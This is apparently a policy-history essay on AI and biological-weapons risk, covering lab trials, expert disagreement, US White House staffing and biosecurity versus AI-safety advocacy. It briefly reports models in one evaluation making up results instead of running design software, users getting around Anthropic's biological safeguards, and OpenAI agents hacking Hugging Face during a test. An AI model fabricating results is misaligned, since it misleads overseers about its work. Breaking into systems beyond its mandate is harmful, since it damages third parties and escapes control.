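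The Active Site trial gives each side some support. Its designers expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn sterile technique and what healthy cells look like from a mentor. More than half of the participants without AI succeeded, which is good evidence for Jia and colleagues' claim that some tacit knowledge is easier to acquire than specialists assume. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, even though they were given a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to arrange.

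The trial also excluded advantages that an attacker could have. Participants worked only four hours a day, could not study at home, and had to stop after eight weeks. A determined attacker might spend a year or ask an experienced friend for help. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is mainly about whole weapons programmes, in which specialists have to work together, so an experiment on individuals can't refute it. On the evidence so far, manual skill is one of several barriers, and its importance depends on the task.

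### Chatbots or biological design tools?

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* shows how much specialists disagreed in private. The organisation, a career-advice group in the effective altruism movement, interviewed more than a dozen mid-career and senior people from governments, foundations, universities and companies. The interviews seem to date from around the time of the Bletchley summit. 80,000 Hours picked people it considered trustworthy, so their answers show the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

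One expert found ChatGPT "completely uninteresting" as a threat and dismissed warnings about it as "hyperbolic sci-fi stories". The same expert worried that biological design tools might produce dangerous sequences that DNA suppliers' software would not recognise. Another was less worried about chatbots than many people were, but thought AI applied to biology had enabled more people to create a given threat.

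A third expert worried most about what chatbots could do for someone who did not know what to ask. This expert said that most would-be attackers don't know how to think about a weapon as a whole system, and that AI might soon guide them without much prompting. Relman described something similar more than two years later, when he said a chatbot had raised points he had not asked about. His experience counts against the view that chatbots are only a faster way to search, though it doesn't show that a novice could use the answers.

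In March 2025 the National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, the study that Biden's 2023 order had commissioned. The study committee concluded that AI tools could help design toxins and other fairly simple molecules but could not design an entirely new virus, partly because suitable training data was lacking. It recommended that the government watch for new data sets as well as new abilities, because the data would probably come first.

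Since the committee's finding about viruses, AI has been used to design viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* credits Stanford University and the Arc Institute with this August 2026 work. The work does not show that AI could design a virus able to get past the human immune system and spread from person to person, but it makes the committee's finding a poor guide to what will remain impossible. Brian Hie of Stanford, who used the AI system Evo in this kind of work, told the New York Times that newer versions might help fight cancer and could also create new toxins.

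Researchers have also begun to test whether chatbots can operate design tools, the combination Sandbrink worried about in 2023. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tested several language models on tasks with protein design software. The models generally understood how to judge whether a structure was stable, but were worse at planning a design and picking the most promising results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, often stopped early, and some models made up results instead of running the software.

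Chatbots can carry out individual steps but can't yet be relied on for the whole job. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), RAND's first assessment of the same question, called for targeted testing of whether such systems can produce designs. If these systems become reliable, it will make less sense to argue about whether chatbots or design tools matter more, because a beginner could use the design tools through a chatbot.

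### Lone attackers and governments

Dario Amodei and many of the specialists who testified to Congress worried mainly about individuals and small groups. In a 2026 essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Amodei wrote that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He thought there might be many such people and that one of them would eventually use an easy way to kill millions.

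History suggests that few people attempt biological attacks. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years. The median number of deaths was zero. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that anyone studying terrorism should first ask "why there is so little of it". Most people don't want to commit terrorism, he said, and those who do rarely have the biological expertise.

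Amodei could accept all of this, because he argues that AI might give motivated people the expertise they lack, and the historical record would then no longer be a good guide. But the record should still affect his estimate of the danger. If few people want to carry out such an attack, better tools will lead to fewer attempts than the number of AI subscribers would suggest. A single successful attack could still be a disaster, especially if the agent spread from person to person.

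Other specialists pay more attention to governments. One 80,000 Hours interviewee thought AI would help both lone attackers and advanced weapons programmes. Chatbots would give lone attackers instructions, while states could use design tools to enhance pathogens "in a much more sophisticated way than in the past". A state already has scientists and laboratories, so a trial with novices provides almost no evidence of how much AI would help it. The biologists in OpenAI's test were more like a state's staff, but they worked alone for a few hours on written tasks.

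Researchers have studied novices partly because they are easy to recruit and because the warning to Congress was about them. This leaves a gap in the evidence about trained scientists. A scientist who lacks one particular skill may gain more from AI than a complete beginner, since the scientist can recognise a wrong answer. How well safeguards work also depends on the attacker. DNA synthesis screening might stop a lone attacker, but a government could make its own DNA.

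### Can a written test stand in for a laboratory trial?

Written tests have produced much more alarming results than laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped develop, has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported in April 2025 that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, who worked on the test, said the results made him "a little nervous", because past attempts to make biological weapons had often failed for lack of expertise.

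By 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times. But novices who took the test with a model's help averaged only 28%, which was better than the experts but much worse than the models alone. The figures came from a study by Scale AI's research division, which measured how much AI helped novices with biology tasks on a computer. The participants seem to have missed much of the help the models could have given, because they asked poor questions or rejected good answers.

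The Active Site trial started two months after TIME's report and used some of the same models. Together, the two studies show that a model can beat virologists on a written test without helping a beginner much in the lab. Hong and colleagues suggest one reason is that specialists write the test questions in technical language that already contains most of the relevant details. A beginner looking at a dish of dying cells may not know which details matter.

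RAND has published both kinds of conclusion. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) use examples of models' answers to argue that the models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. This claim is much stronger than the 2024 RAND finding by Mouton and colleagues. The models had improved in between, but the evidence was also different, because Brent and McKelvey judged the models' answers while Mouton and colleagues compared people who had a chatbot with people who did not.

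Written tests are much faster than laboratory trials, so a company can give a new model hundreds of questions before releasing it. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, but the results didn't appear until February 2026, when people were already using newer models. A government that accepted only laboratory trials would always be making rules for old systems.

It makes sense to use quick tests to decide which models need a closer look, and occasional trials to learn what the scores mean in practice. Trials of this kind have begun in government laboratories. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Los Alamos National Laboratory began in July 2024 to assess how GPT-4o could help people with standard tasks such as keeping cells alive. As its title suggests, the paper focuses mainly on dangers that could reach the scale of a pandemic,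 as Tom Inglesby, one of its co-authors, had in his Senate testimony.

### Does AI distract from ordinary pandemic defence?

One specialist who spoke to 80,000 Hours knew several colleagues who had left biosecurity entirely in the previous year to work on AI, and thought this "might be a mistake if it lasts", though the same person also thought that some people still in the field should switch to AI. Another expert had heard for 20 years that each new technology would turn everyone into a bioterrorist, and found the discussion of AI "a little too alarmist".

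Gigi Gronvall, who wants more money for vaccines and hospitals as well as DNA synthesis screening, is close to a middle position. One of the anonymous experts, whose priorities had not changed much because of AI, wanted the field to keep restricting access to dangerous materials and preparing for outbreaks, "but with renewed urgency".

It is hard to show that AI has drawn money away from biodefence, which has had other problems. SFist reported that the Trump administration had cut some of its funding and left key posts empty. AI can also bring in new money. In 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to use AI to speed up research on diseases, medicines and vaccines, and to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon.

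The loss of people may be harder to make up. Another anonymous expert thought that only a small group worldwide had spent more than a few hundred hours on AI and biology. A field that small can't easily staff AI companies, government testing bodies and public health agencies at the same time. If its best people all move to AI, fewer will be left to prepare for a natural pandemic, which could happen even if the forecasts about chatbots are wrong.

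### How much proof is enough?

Many of these disagreements are about facts. A larger trial with current models could show whether novices now complete the core tasks more often. Researchers could also compare trained biologists with and without AI, or test how well a chatbot runs design software. The results would not remove all doubt, but both sides could say in advance which results would change their minds, as the forecasters did before the Active Site trial.

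People would still disagree about the risk even with better measurements. Suppose *n* groups attempt an attack, each has a probability *p* of success, and a successful attack does an amount of harm *c*. The expected harm is *n* × *p* × *c*, so if AI multiplies the probability of success by 1.4, expected harm rises by 40%. Someone who thinks *p* is close to zero will see this as a small increase in a tiny risk, while others who think an attack could kill millions may find the same increase unacceptable. The trial can't settle this disagreement because it estimated only AI's effect on a few laboratory tasks, not *n* or *c*.

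People who agreed on all three numbers could still want different policies. Inglesby's colleagues at Johns Hopkins had favoured acting before there was proof, and Sella Nevo of RAND took a similar view in 2026. He said nobody knew exactly how fast AI's abilities in biology would advance or who would try to exploit them first, but "the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, by contrast, had wanted to see evidence first.

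The evidence needed to justify a safeguard should depend on what the safeguard would cost if the warning turned out to be wrong. DNA synthesis screening is fairly cheap and would be useful even without AI, which probably explains why people who disagree about chatbots support it. The anonymous expert who dismissed ChatGPT considered screening "incredibly important". Esvelt, Gronvall and Drew Endy of Stanford differ in emphasis, but all three saw value in the stricter American policy of November 2026.

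Restrictions on AI models or biological data are harder to justify on the same evidence, because they could slow the search for new drugs. One of the experts 80,000 Hours interviewed counted screening, tests of AI models and controlled access to the most capable ones among the "no-brainer" measures. The same expert called limits on AI training data "a really tough question" and thought that all the obvious measures together would only partly reduce the risk.

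## Did the specialists' influence depend on colleagues inside government?

Under President Biden, as many as 30 people in the White House worked on biological security. Under President Trump the team shrank, and at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. Trump's officials still gave biosecurity specialists some of what they wanted, including a stricter policy on DNA synthesis screening, but the policy came late. Trump left biology out of his June 2026 order on advanced AI. By then several former officials were making their case from universities and think tanks, and AI companies were themselves briefing the government on biology.

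### Biden's team and what became of it

The figure of 30 comes from three former officials who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post in August 2026. Two had worked for both presidents and one only for Biden, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, the Post's story as carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The team gave senior officials scientific advice and coordinated the agencies that deal with biological hazards. This work was necessary because no single federal agency has ever been responsible for biosecurity.

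Some people in the White House could follow outside experts' technical arguments. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes how Rocco Casagrande, whose firm had tested Anthropic's models, brought a box of a dozen test tubes to a briefing for officials. He had chosen the contents on a chatbot's advice to show how AI could teach people to make dangerous viruses. An official needs some knowledge of biology to see that this demonstration shows little about what a beginner could do.

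After Trump took office in January 2025, the White House removed all the staff of its Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. According to two of the former officials, it also closed the National Security Council's unit for health security. Reorganisations broke up parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that had dealt with biological threats. The White House revived the pandemic office in the spring of 2026, when Ebola was spreading in Africa.

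A small, changing group took over the work. Its members included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-time worker from RAND, two CIA employees with little experience of the subject, and an Air Force doctor. The fellow could not have read the secret intelligence on foreign weapons programmes. RAND could evidently still place someone in the White House, though that person worked only part-time and could not do the work of a team.

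A White House official did not answer the Post's questions about staffing, but said that the administration had been developing policy for more than a year and that Biden's screening policy had been inadequate despite all the people who worked on it. The second claim has some merit, because Biden's framework let DNA suppliers vouch for themselves. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* calls the November 2026 replacement a "workable" system for federally funded science. A large staff also did not make Biden's policies last, since Trump revoked the AI order on his first day in office.

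The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* warned against treating every reorganisation as a sign of decline. Trump's officials had moved pandemic preparedness into the National Security Council, where other biodefence work already was, and the Atlantic Council thought the separate office had kept the two apart. But it agreed that there were now too few staff, and wanted the national security adviser to take charge of biodefence and hire more. The paper took its staff numbers from the Post, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

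The former officials may overrate their old jobs, but the White House did not dispute their account when the Post asked. Spending fell much less sharply than staffing. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, found that federal biosecurity spending peaked in 2024 and declined slightly in Trump's first year, although the administration was proposing further cuts.

### Biology in the 2025 plan but not the 2026 order

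Biology remained part of AI policy in 2025, which suggests that the specialists' influence did not depend entirely on that team. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed DNA synthesis screening. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, was to lead tests of advanced AI systems for national security risks, working with AI developers and with agencies that had expertise in biological risks.

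The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advised CAISI to decide which outcomes it most wanted to prevent, with pandemics at the top, then work out which AI abilities could lead to those outcomes and build tests for those abilities. The Center had ranked the dangers the same way when it met Biden's officials in 2023. CAISI did not need a White House biosecurity team to do this work. Fortune reported that by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including some unreleased ones, although not all of the evaluations concerned biology.

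The June 2026 order was narrower. Companies could choose to give the government their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). An earlier version had allowed 90 days. A classified benchmark of cyber capabilities would help determine which models qualified (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026). A model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking might therefore escape review. mattsbiodefense (2026) wrote in the biodefence newsletter *Five Things* that biology was "conspicuously" outside the order's scope.

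The lack of specialists in the White House may have contributed. The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the drafting, according to *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, the institute that places fellows in government. That office had a few dozen staff, roughly as many as Biden's biosecurity team had. CAISI had a mandate to test for biological risks, but the order only required other agencies to consult its parent, NIST. The Commerce Department, which oversees both, declined to discuss CAISI's lack of a role, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported.

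Events probably mattered at least as much. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks the day Anthropic announced the model. No AI system had caused comparable alarm about biology. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, expected one to soon, but Horizon noted that many people were sceptical.

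Biden's 2023 order suggests that biology didn't need such a shock to be included. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* said readers might be surprised to find DNA synthesis in an order about AI. Specialists inside the White House in 2026 might have won a few paragraphs on biology in the same way, but they would have been working for a president far more reluctant to regulate AI. Two orders are too few to separate the effect of staff from that of events and presidents.

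The gap between cybersecurity and biology soon widened. In July the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the June order had required. AI companies, banks and utilities would use it to find and fix software weaknesses (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The order created nothing similar for biology.

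Officials may be asking about biology in private. They finished the framework for reviewing models by early August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model for a review he called "productive", but outsiders can't tell whether anyone tested Astra's abilities in biology.

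### New steps from the summer of 2026

The White House took up AI and biology again through its rules on laboratory research. On 20 July its science office approved a policy on dangerous experiments to replace Biden's 2024 policy, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that the policy applies when scientists plan to make or modify an agent that came out of computer-based research and meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. It does not prohibit purely computational work, such as building a biological design tool, unless the work involves a country or other entity of concern.

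The science office also said it would convene a group of agencies to monitor advances in AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). In August Politico reported a new White House initiative on the biological danger, involving the cybersecurity office and a senior official from the Department of Health and Human Services. The Post cited this as a sign of growing interest in the danger but did not describe the initiative's staff, budget or powers.

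That autumn Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls for biosecurity and other risks, and on 5 November the White House issued its screening policy. Neither compelled AI developers to test their models for biological risk.

Hopkins attributes the momentum behind screening to biosecurity incidents, industry support and bipartisan agreement. None of these depends on allies in the White House, which may be why screening survived the loss of staff better than AI model testing did.

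### Former officials make the case from outside

Steph Guerra is a biologist who joined the federal government about six months before the COVID pandemic. She worked at the White House science office and then at NIST, where she built up the government's ability to test AI models for national security risks. She later moved to RAND and led the report *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, published in August 2026.

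Guerra's report deals with events at least ten times the scale of COVID. COVID has caused about 7 million confirmed deaths, and ten times that number would fall within the range she gives for the 1918 influenza pandemic, 50 to 100 million. In a podcast from RAND (2026), she said that AI could help someone overcome the obstacles to acquiring a weapon, get around controls on materials, or design something not found in nature. She proposed nine safeguards, because an attacker might get past any one of them but would have more trouble with all nine. Someone has to coordinate the agencies that run these safeguards, which was the job of the White House team that Trump's officials had let go.

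Raj Panjabi drew on his time at the White House to argue for deciding in advance what should count as an emergency. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes a night in 2023 when H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to tell Biden at once. Panjabi's team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would be the sign of a possible pandemic, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases, so he advised waiting.

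He wanted the same discipline for AI and named three warning signs. The first was someone without advanced training using AI to solve laboratory problems that had previously needed an expert's judgement. The second was an order for a dangerous DNA sequence that AI had designed, or an attempt to run one through an automated laboratory. The third was proof that AI had greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. He paired these signs with independent tests of AI models before release, tools for tracing AI-made designs, and wider screening.

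The comparison with bird flu is imperfect because doctors can check hospital records for sustained spread between people, whereas Panjabi did not say how large a reduction in experience would count as a warning sign. Some of his remedies would also have to be in place before anyone could see that sign. For example, a supplier can hardly tell that AI designed a sequence unless the design tool has marked it. His main complaint is still a good one, because the White House accord leaves companies to judge when a risk is serious enough to act on.

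*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) brought more former officials together in one project at Harvard. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall had been Biden's homeland security adviser. Her contributors included Ashish Jha, who had coordinated Biden's COVID response, and her advisers included Jason Matheny of RAND. The report argues that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and automated laboratories were giving new groups abilities that only state weapons programmes once had. Its topics range from the risks of general-purpose AI to detecting outbreaks and working out who caused them, and it returns to the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rules for AI companies.

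Former officials can criticise the government openly and have more time to write, but they no longer routinely see drafts. A biosecurity official who read the June order before Trump signed it could have asked why it covered only hacking, while Guerra or Panjabi would normally have had to wait until it was published. They are also still a small circle; Drew Endy advised the Harvard project, and David Relman and Ben Buchanan contributed ideas to it.

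### When AI companies do the briefing

OpenAI also gave officials its own account of the danger. In the summer of 2025 its researchers concluded that its models were close to a "high" level of biological capability, which the company defines as significantly increasing existing risks of severe harm. It briefed the administration, and that July it hosted more than 50 government experts at its San Francisco headquarters to discuss using AI for biological defence. In 2026 it gave another series of briefings to the White House and half a dozen agencies, according to an anonymous Post source familiar with the meetings.

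The 50 guests show that the government still employed people who knew the subject, even while the White House had few of them. These officials also had good reason to hear from OpenAI, which knows its unreleased models better than anyone outside the company can. But OpenAI decides which results to show and how to describe them, and it wants officials to use Rosalind, its version of GPT for biological defence. *Five Things* observed that AI companies were selling "the 'antidote' to their own 'poison'", though it accepted that AI would probably be needed to screen DNA and noted that there were alternatives to OpenAI's models.

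In September 2026, Anthropic reported that people had got around its biological safeguards. CBS News wrote that the company had stopped potential efforts by scientists to do research that could have led to biological weapons. Panjabi counted five cases of misuse and emphasised one that involved H5N1. The Congressional Research Service noted that the users were "working scientists" and that Anthropic did not claim they "intended harm". An official who heard only the accounts from CBS and Panjabi might think Anthropic had caught would-be attackers. To judge the cases independently, someone in government would need to understand the experiments and see more than Anthropic's summary.

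OpenAI also said in July 2026 that leading Chinese models, which anyone can obtain for free, lacked protections like its own. The warning could be important, but it came from a competitor. CAISI could check such a claim, since it had already evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. But CAISI's future was uncertain, because some testing work seemed to be moving to the National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic intelligence and cybersecurity. OpenAI lobbied to keep CAISI's role in testing, even though a weaker CAISI would leave officials more dependent on what companies told them.

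Horizon responded to the shortage by starting a fellowship to move AI security experts into federal offices quickly. This could help, although critics had objected to its earlier fellowships because Open Philanthropy paid for them. Britain has kept specialists in its AI Security Institute, but it also relies on AI companies. According to a British government announcement reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, OpenAI and Anthropic's contributions of up to £200 million to the new lab will consist of computing, credits for using their models, technical support and access to restricted systems.

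## What did their standing add, compared with AI safety advocates?

Biosecurity specialists' standing got them into hearings, briefings and drafting work, but it did not win them the compulsory tests of powerful AI models that they and AI safety advocates both wanted. Officials acted mainly on DNA synthesis screening, which agencies already knew how to carry out. AI safety advocates are people in campaign groups and research organisations who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, often by escaping human control. They approached many of the same legislators in the same years, so comparing the two groups helps show what the specialists' standing added.

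### What made up their standing

AI specialists also had recognised expertise. No biosecurity specialist testified at the July 2023 Senate hearing where Dario Amodei gave his warning, but Senator Richard Blumenthal called the three AI witnesses "true experts". He said they made up one of the most distinguished panels he had seen in 12 years in Congress, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record.

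Campaigners were in a weaker position than AI scientists. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she lacked the authority to make a convincing case for extinction risk on her own. She worked for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of AI far more capable than people. When she met British parliamentarians, she showed them a 2023 statement on extinction risk and pointed out the Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads who had signed it. Amodei had also relied on other people's standing when he told senators about "world-class biosecurity experts" who were not in the room.

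A clearer advantage was that RAND had staff with security clearances and Gryphon Scientific had federal contracts, which few AI safety groups could match in 2023. The gap narrowed as governments hired AI safety researchers such as Paul Christiano and Jade Leung for their own testing teams.

Officials also knew many of the specialists personally. Teran reports that the panel at one NTI briefing for congressional staff included Daniel Gastfriend, the White House official responsible for biodefence and pandemic preparedness, so staff could hear about the danger from both the government and a nonprofit. The Hoover Institution says Drew Endy's team held a dozen meetings with members of Congress, their staff and senior administration officials during a two-day visit to Washington.

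But advocates could get meetings too. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, and García Martínez found that unsolicited emails worked better than she had expected. It was rarer to be consulted while officials were still writing a policy, as RAND was on Biden's AI order.

The specialists also asked for something that fitted existing government work. Officials had already published screening guidance, and agencies attached conditions to research grants. Testing AI models for dangerous abilities, by contrast, required new offices, staff and methods.

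Both parties accepted screening, but AI safety also had bipartisan support in Congress. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down advanced AI systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Support differed more in the White House, where President Trump kept and tightened the screening policy but in September called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

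### What research on credibility can explain

Psychologists have studied the effect of a speaker's reputation since at least 1951, when Hovland and Weiss laid the groundwork for research on trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. Later researchers also considered qualities such as a speaker's qualifications and expertise. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) distinguishes between the credibility of the source, the medium and the message. A senator could therefore trust Tom Inglesby as a physician and still doubt his claim that AI might help create a new pandemic virus.

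*The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (2023) found that telling people where a message came from had a small but statistically significant effect on how they evaluated it, with a slight preference for human-written messages. If a witness's title has a similarly small effect, it would rarely decide a vote by itself.

Neither paper studied how legislators judge experts, so the results apply only loosely. A legislator also has to think about voters, party leaders and lobbyists, and often relies on staff to summarise the evidence and recommend a position. According to García Martínez, British MPs have three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems. A familiar institution or a medical degree probably matters more to people with so little time, because it helps them decide what to read.

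NTI argues that policymakers gain confidence when they hear the same message from industry, universities and security specialists, and it built its AI forum partly for that reason. That confidence makes sense if the speakers reached their views separately, but those who relied on Gryphon's tests in 2023 had not.

### Requests and results

The table compares the main requests of AI safety advocates, and of AI scientists who shared their concerns, with those of biosecurity specialists. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) reported the table's first call for rules on biological AI models.

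| Request | Who asked | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or ban the most powerful AI | The Future of Life Institute in a 2023 open letter; ControlAI from 2025 | Passed no such law in the US or Britain. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a ban in September 2026. |
| License developers of large models | Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, July 2023 | Blumenthal backed licensing at the same hearing, but Biden's order left it out and Congress passed no law. |
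| Make outside testing compulsory | Bengio and Russell, July 2023; a coalition of advocacy groups, September 2026 | Biden required reports on companies' own tests in October 2023. Trump revoked this in January 2025 and set up voluntary reviews in June 2026. |
| Make tests for pandemic risk compulsory | Inglesby, November 2023; four biosecurity organisations, April 2024 | Tested some models for biological risks by agreement with companies, but did not compel them. |
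| Set rules for the riskiest biological AI models | Biosecurity experts, August 2024; Pannu, December 2025 | Promised in July 2026 to monitor advances, but set no general safety rules for these models. |
| Make DNA synthesis screening compulsory | Inglesby, November 2023, and many others | Biden's officials made it a condition of research funding in April 2024. Trump's officials issued a stricter version in November 2026. A law for all buyers is still before Congress. |

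The most useful comparison is between the third and fourth rows, where specialists and advocates both asked for compulsory tests of AI models and neither group got them. If standing had decided the outcome, Inglesby should have done better than Bengio and Russell. The same specialists did much better when they asked for screening, which suggests that the request mattered more than who made it.

The specialists may have helped to start voluntary testing, which makes their influence hard to compare with that of the advocates. The British taskforce hired Gryphon, and government testers in both countries now examine AI models for biological risks. Without the specialists, advocates might still have persuaded governments to run some tests, but they could not easily have judged which answers about virology were dangerous.

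Senator Amy Klobuchar took up both causes. In July 2023 she warned that if Congress didn't act soon, it "could decay into not just partisanship but inaction". By January 2026 she and Tom Cotton had introduced their screening bill. In September she was negotiating a wider AI safety bill with two Republicans, John Thune and Ted Cruz. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of that month, and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election. She got further with the narrower screening bill, though neither proposal had become law.

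### Whom officials said they believed

Blumenthal was open to warnings about both biosecurity and broader AI risks. He asked about testers' qualifications because of Anthropic's biosecurity experts, but he also praised the AI witnesses for "objective, fact-based views" on dangers that included human extinction. Cory Booker, a Democratic senator, was less receptive to the broader warnings. He told POLITICO's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that he was concerned about existential risks, but gave more weight to AI that people already encountered, such as software that sorts job applications.

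Peter Kyle, then Britain's science and technology secretary, cited an international report led by Bengio at the Munich Security Conference in 2025. Kyle warned that AI models themselves, not just people misusing them, could become dangerous, and said that losing control of advanced AI "must be avoided at all costs". Bengio, an AI scientist, had evidently persuaded a minister to repeat a concern that biosecurity specialists seldom raised.

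None of these politicians compared biosecurity specialists with AI safety advocates. Their remarks show that they took several kinds of expert seriously, but not that they found the biosecurity specialists more persuasive.

Backbenchers also responded to the advocates. García Martínez and her colleagues met with British lawmakers, and one in three of them supported a statement that AI posed an extinction risk and that the most advanced systems needed regulation. People had told ControlAI that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded. ControlAI later counted more than 110 British lawmakers in its coalition.

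Signing a statement is much easier for a politician than passing a law. Eleven MPs co-sponsored an amendment to give ministers binding powers over catastrophic AI risks, but the Commons had not yet considered it when *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* appeared. Biosecurity specialists have not secured a binding law on screening in Britain either, so it is still voluntary.

### Other explanations for the difference

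#### The subject was easier to grasp

Most people already understand that a virus can kill millions, but a machine escaping human control sounds like fiction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. Concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, although campaigners were talking about existential risk more often. The post's author still considers the risk serious but thinks campaigners should open with something more concrete.

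Blumenthal told the 2023 hearing that his constituents focused on the "science fiction image" of an AI out of control, perhaps creating viruses that could start a pandemic. They had not separated the danger of runaway AI from that of misuse, and runaway AI frightened them at least as much. Biological risk was probably easier to turn into policy, because officials could picture the laboratory, the supplier and the order they wanted to check.

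#### Companies agreed

Company support clearly helped screening, which both DNA suppliers and the heads of AI companies had endorsed by June 2026. But on 9 September 2026 OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national AI safety requirements (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Congress did not pass such a bill before the election.

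Trump treated such support as suspicious. After several AI leaders called for slower development that month, he asked when the heads of an industry had ever sought rules that could bankrupt them. Company agreement may make a small request easier to grant, but it did not overcome Trump's opposition to the larger one.

#### Advocates had prepared the ground

By the time Inglesby testified in November 2023, AI scientists had already told Blumenthal and his colleagues about the risk of extinction. The advocates' public campaign probably made senators more willing to listen to a physician with a more specific concern. ControlAI's briefings could not have contributed to this, since they began in late 2024.

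The specialists had already attracted some government interest themselves. White House staff contacted Sean Ekins about his drug-discovery experiment a year before the open letter calling for a pause. Advocates later used the biological warning too. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) praised the senators for discussing existential risks and included Amodei's forecast about biological attacks among its quotations.

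Biosecurity specialists and AI safety advocates also overlapped, so it is hard to credit either group alone. Jason Matheny, Cassidy Nelson and Piers Millett belonged to both, and Open Philanthropy funded people in both.

### What the biological warning left out

The specialists mostly described people misusing AI, which was their field. This focus led to safeguards aimed at people, such as refusing to answer dangerous questions or checking who wants to buy DNA. These measures do little to stop an AI system from breaking into a computer without being asked.

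Officials had heard about the danger of losing control of AI. Russell told the July 2023 hearing that most of his work over the previous decade had been on keeping control of machines more powerful than people. He asked for a kill switch that developers would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. California's legislature passed a kill-switch requirement in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

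In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test by OpenAI. This was close to what Russell had described. Lieu and Moran introduced their kill-switch bill on 23 July, almost exactly three years after his testimony.

Blaming the biosecurity specialists for the delay would be unfair, because they did not tell officials to ignore loss of control, which Biden's order also covered. But Amodei had focused his opening remarks on biology, and the most specific warning senators heard at that hearing was about bioweapons.

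By October 2026 politicians were giving the two dangers similar weight. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a plan for continuous testing and independent audits. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* lists the catastrophic risks the plan covers, including chemical and biological threats, loss of human control, and AI agents escaping from secure test environments.

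### Do events persuade more than experts?

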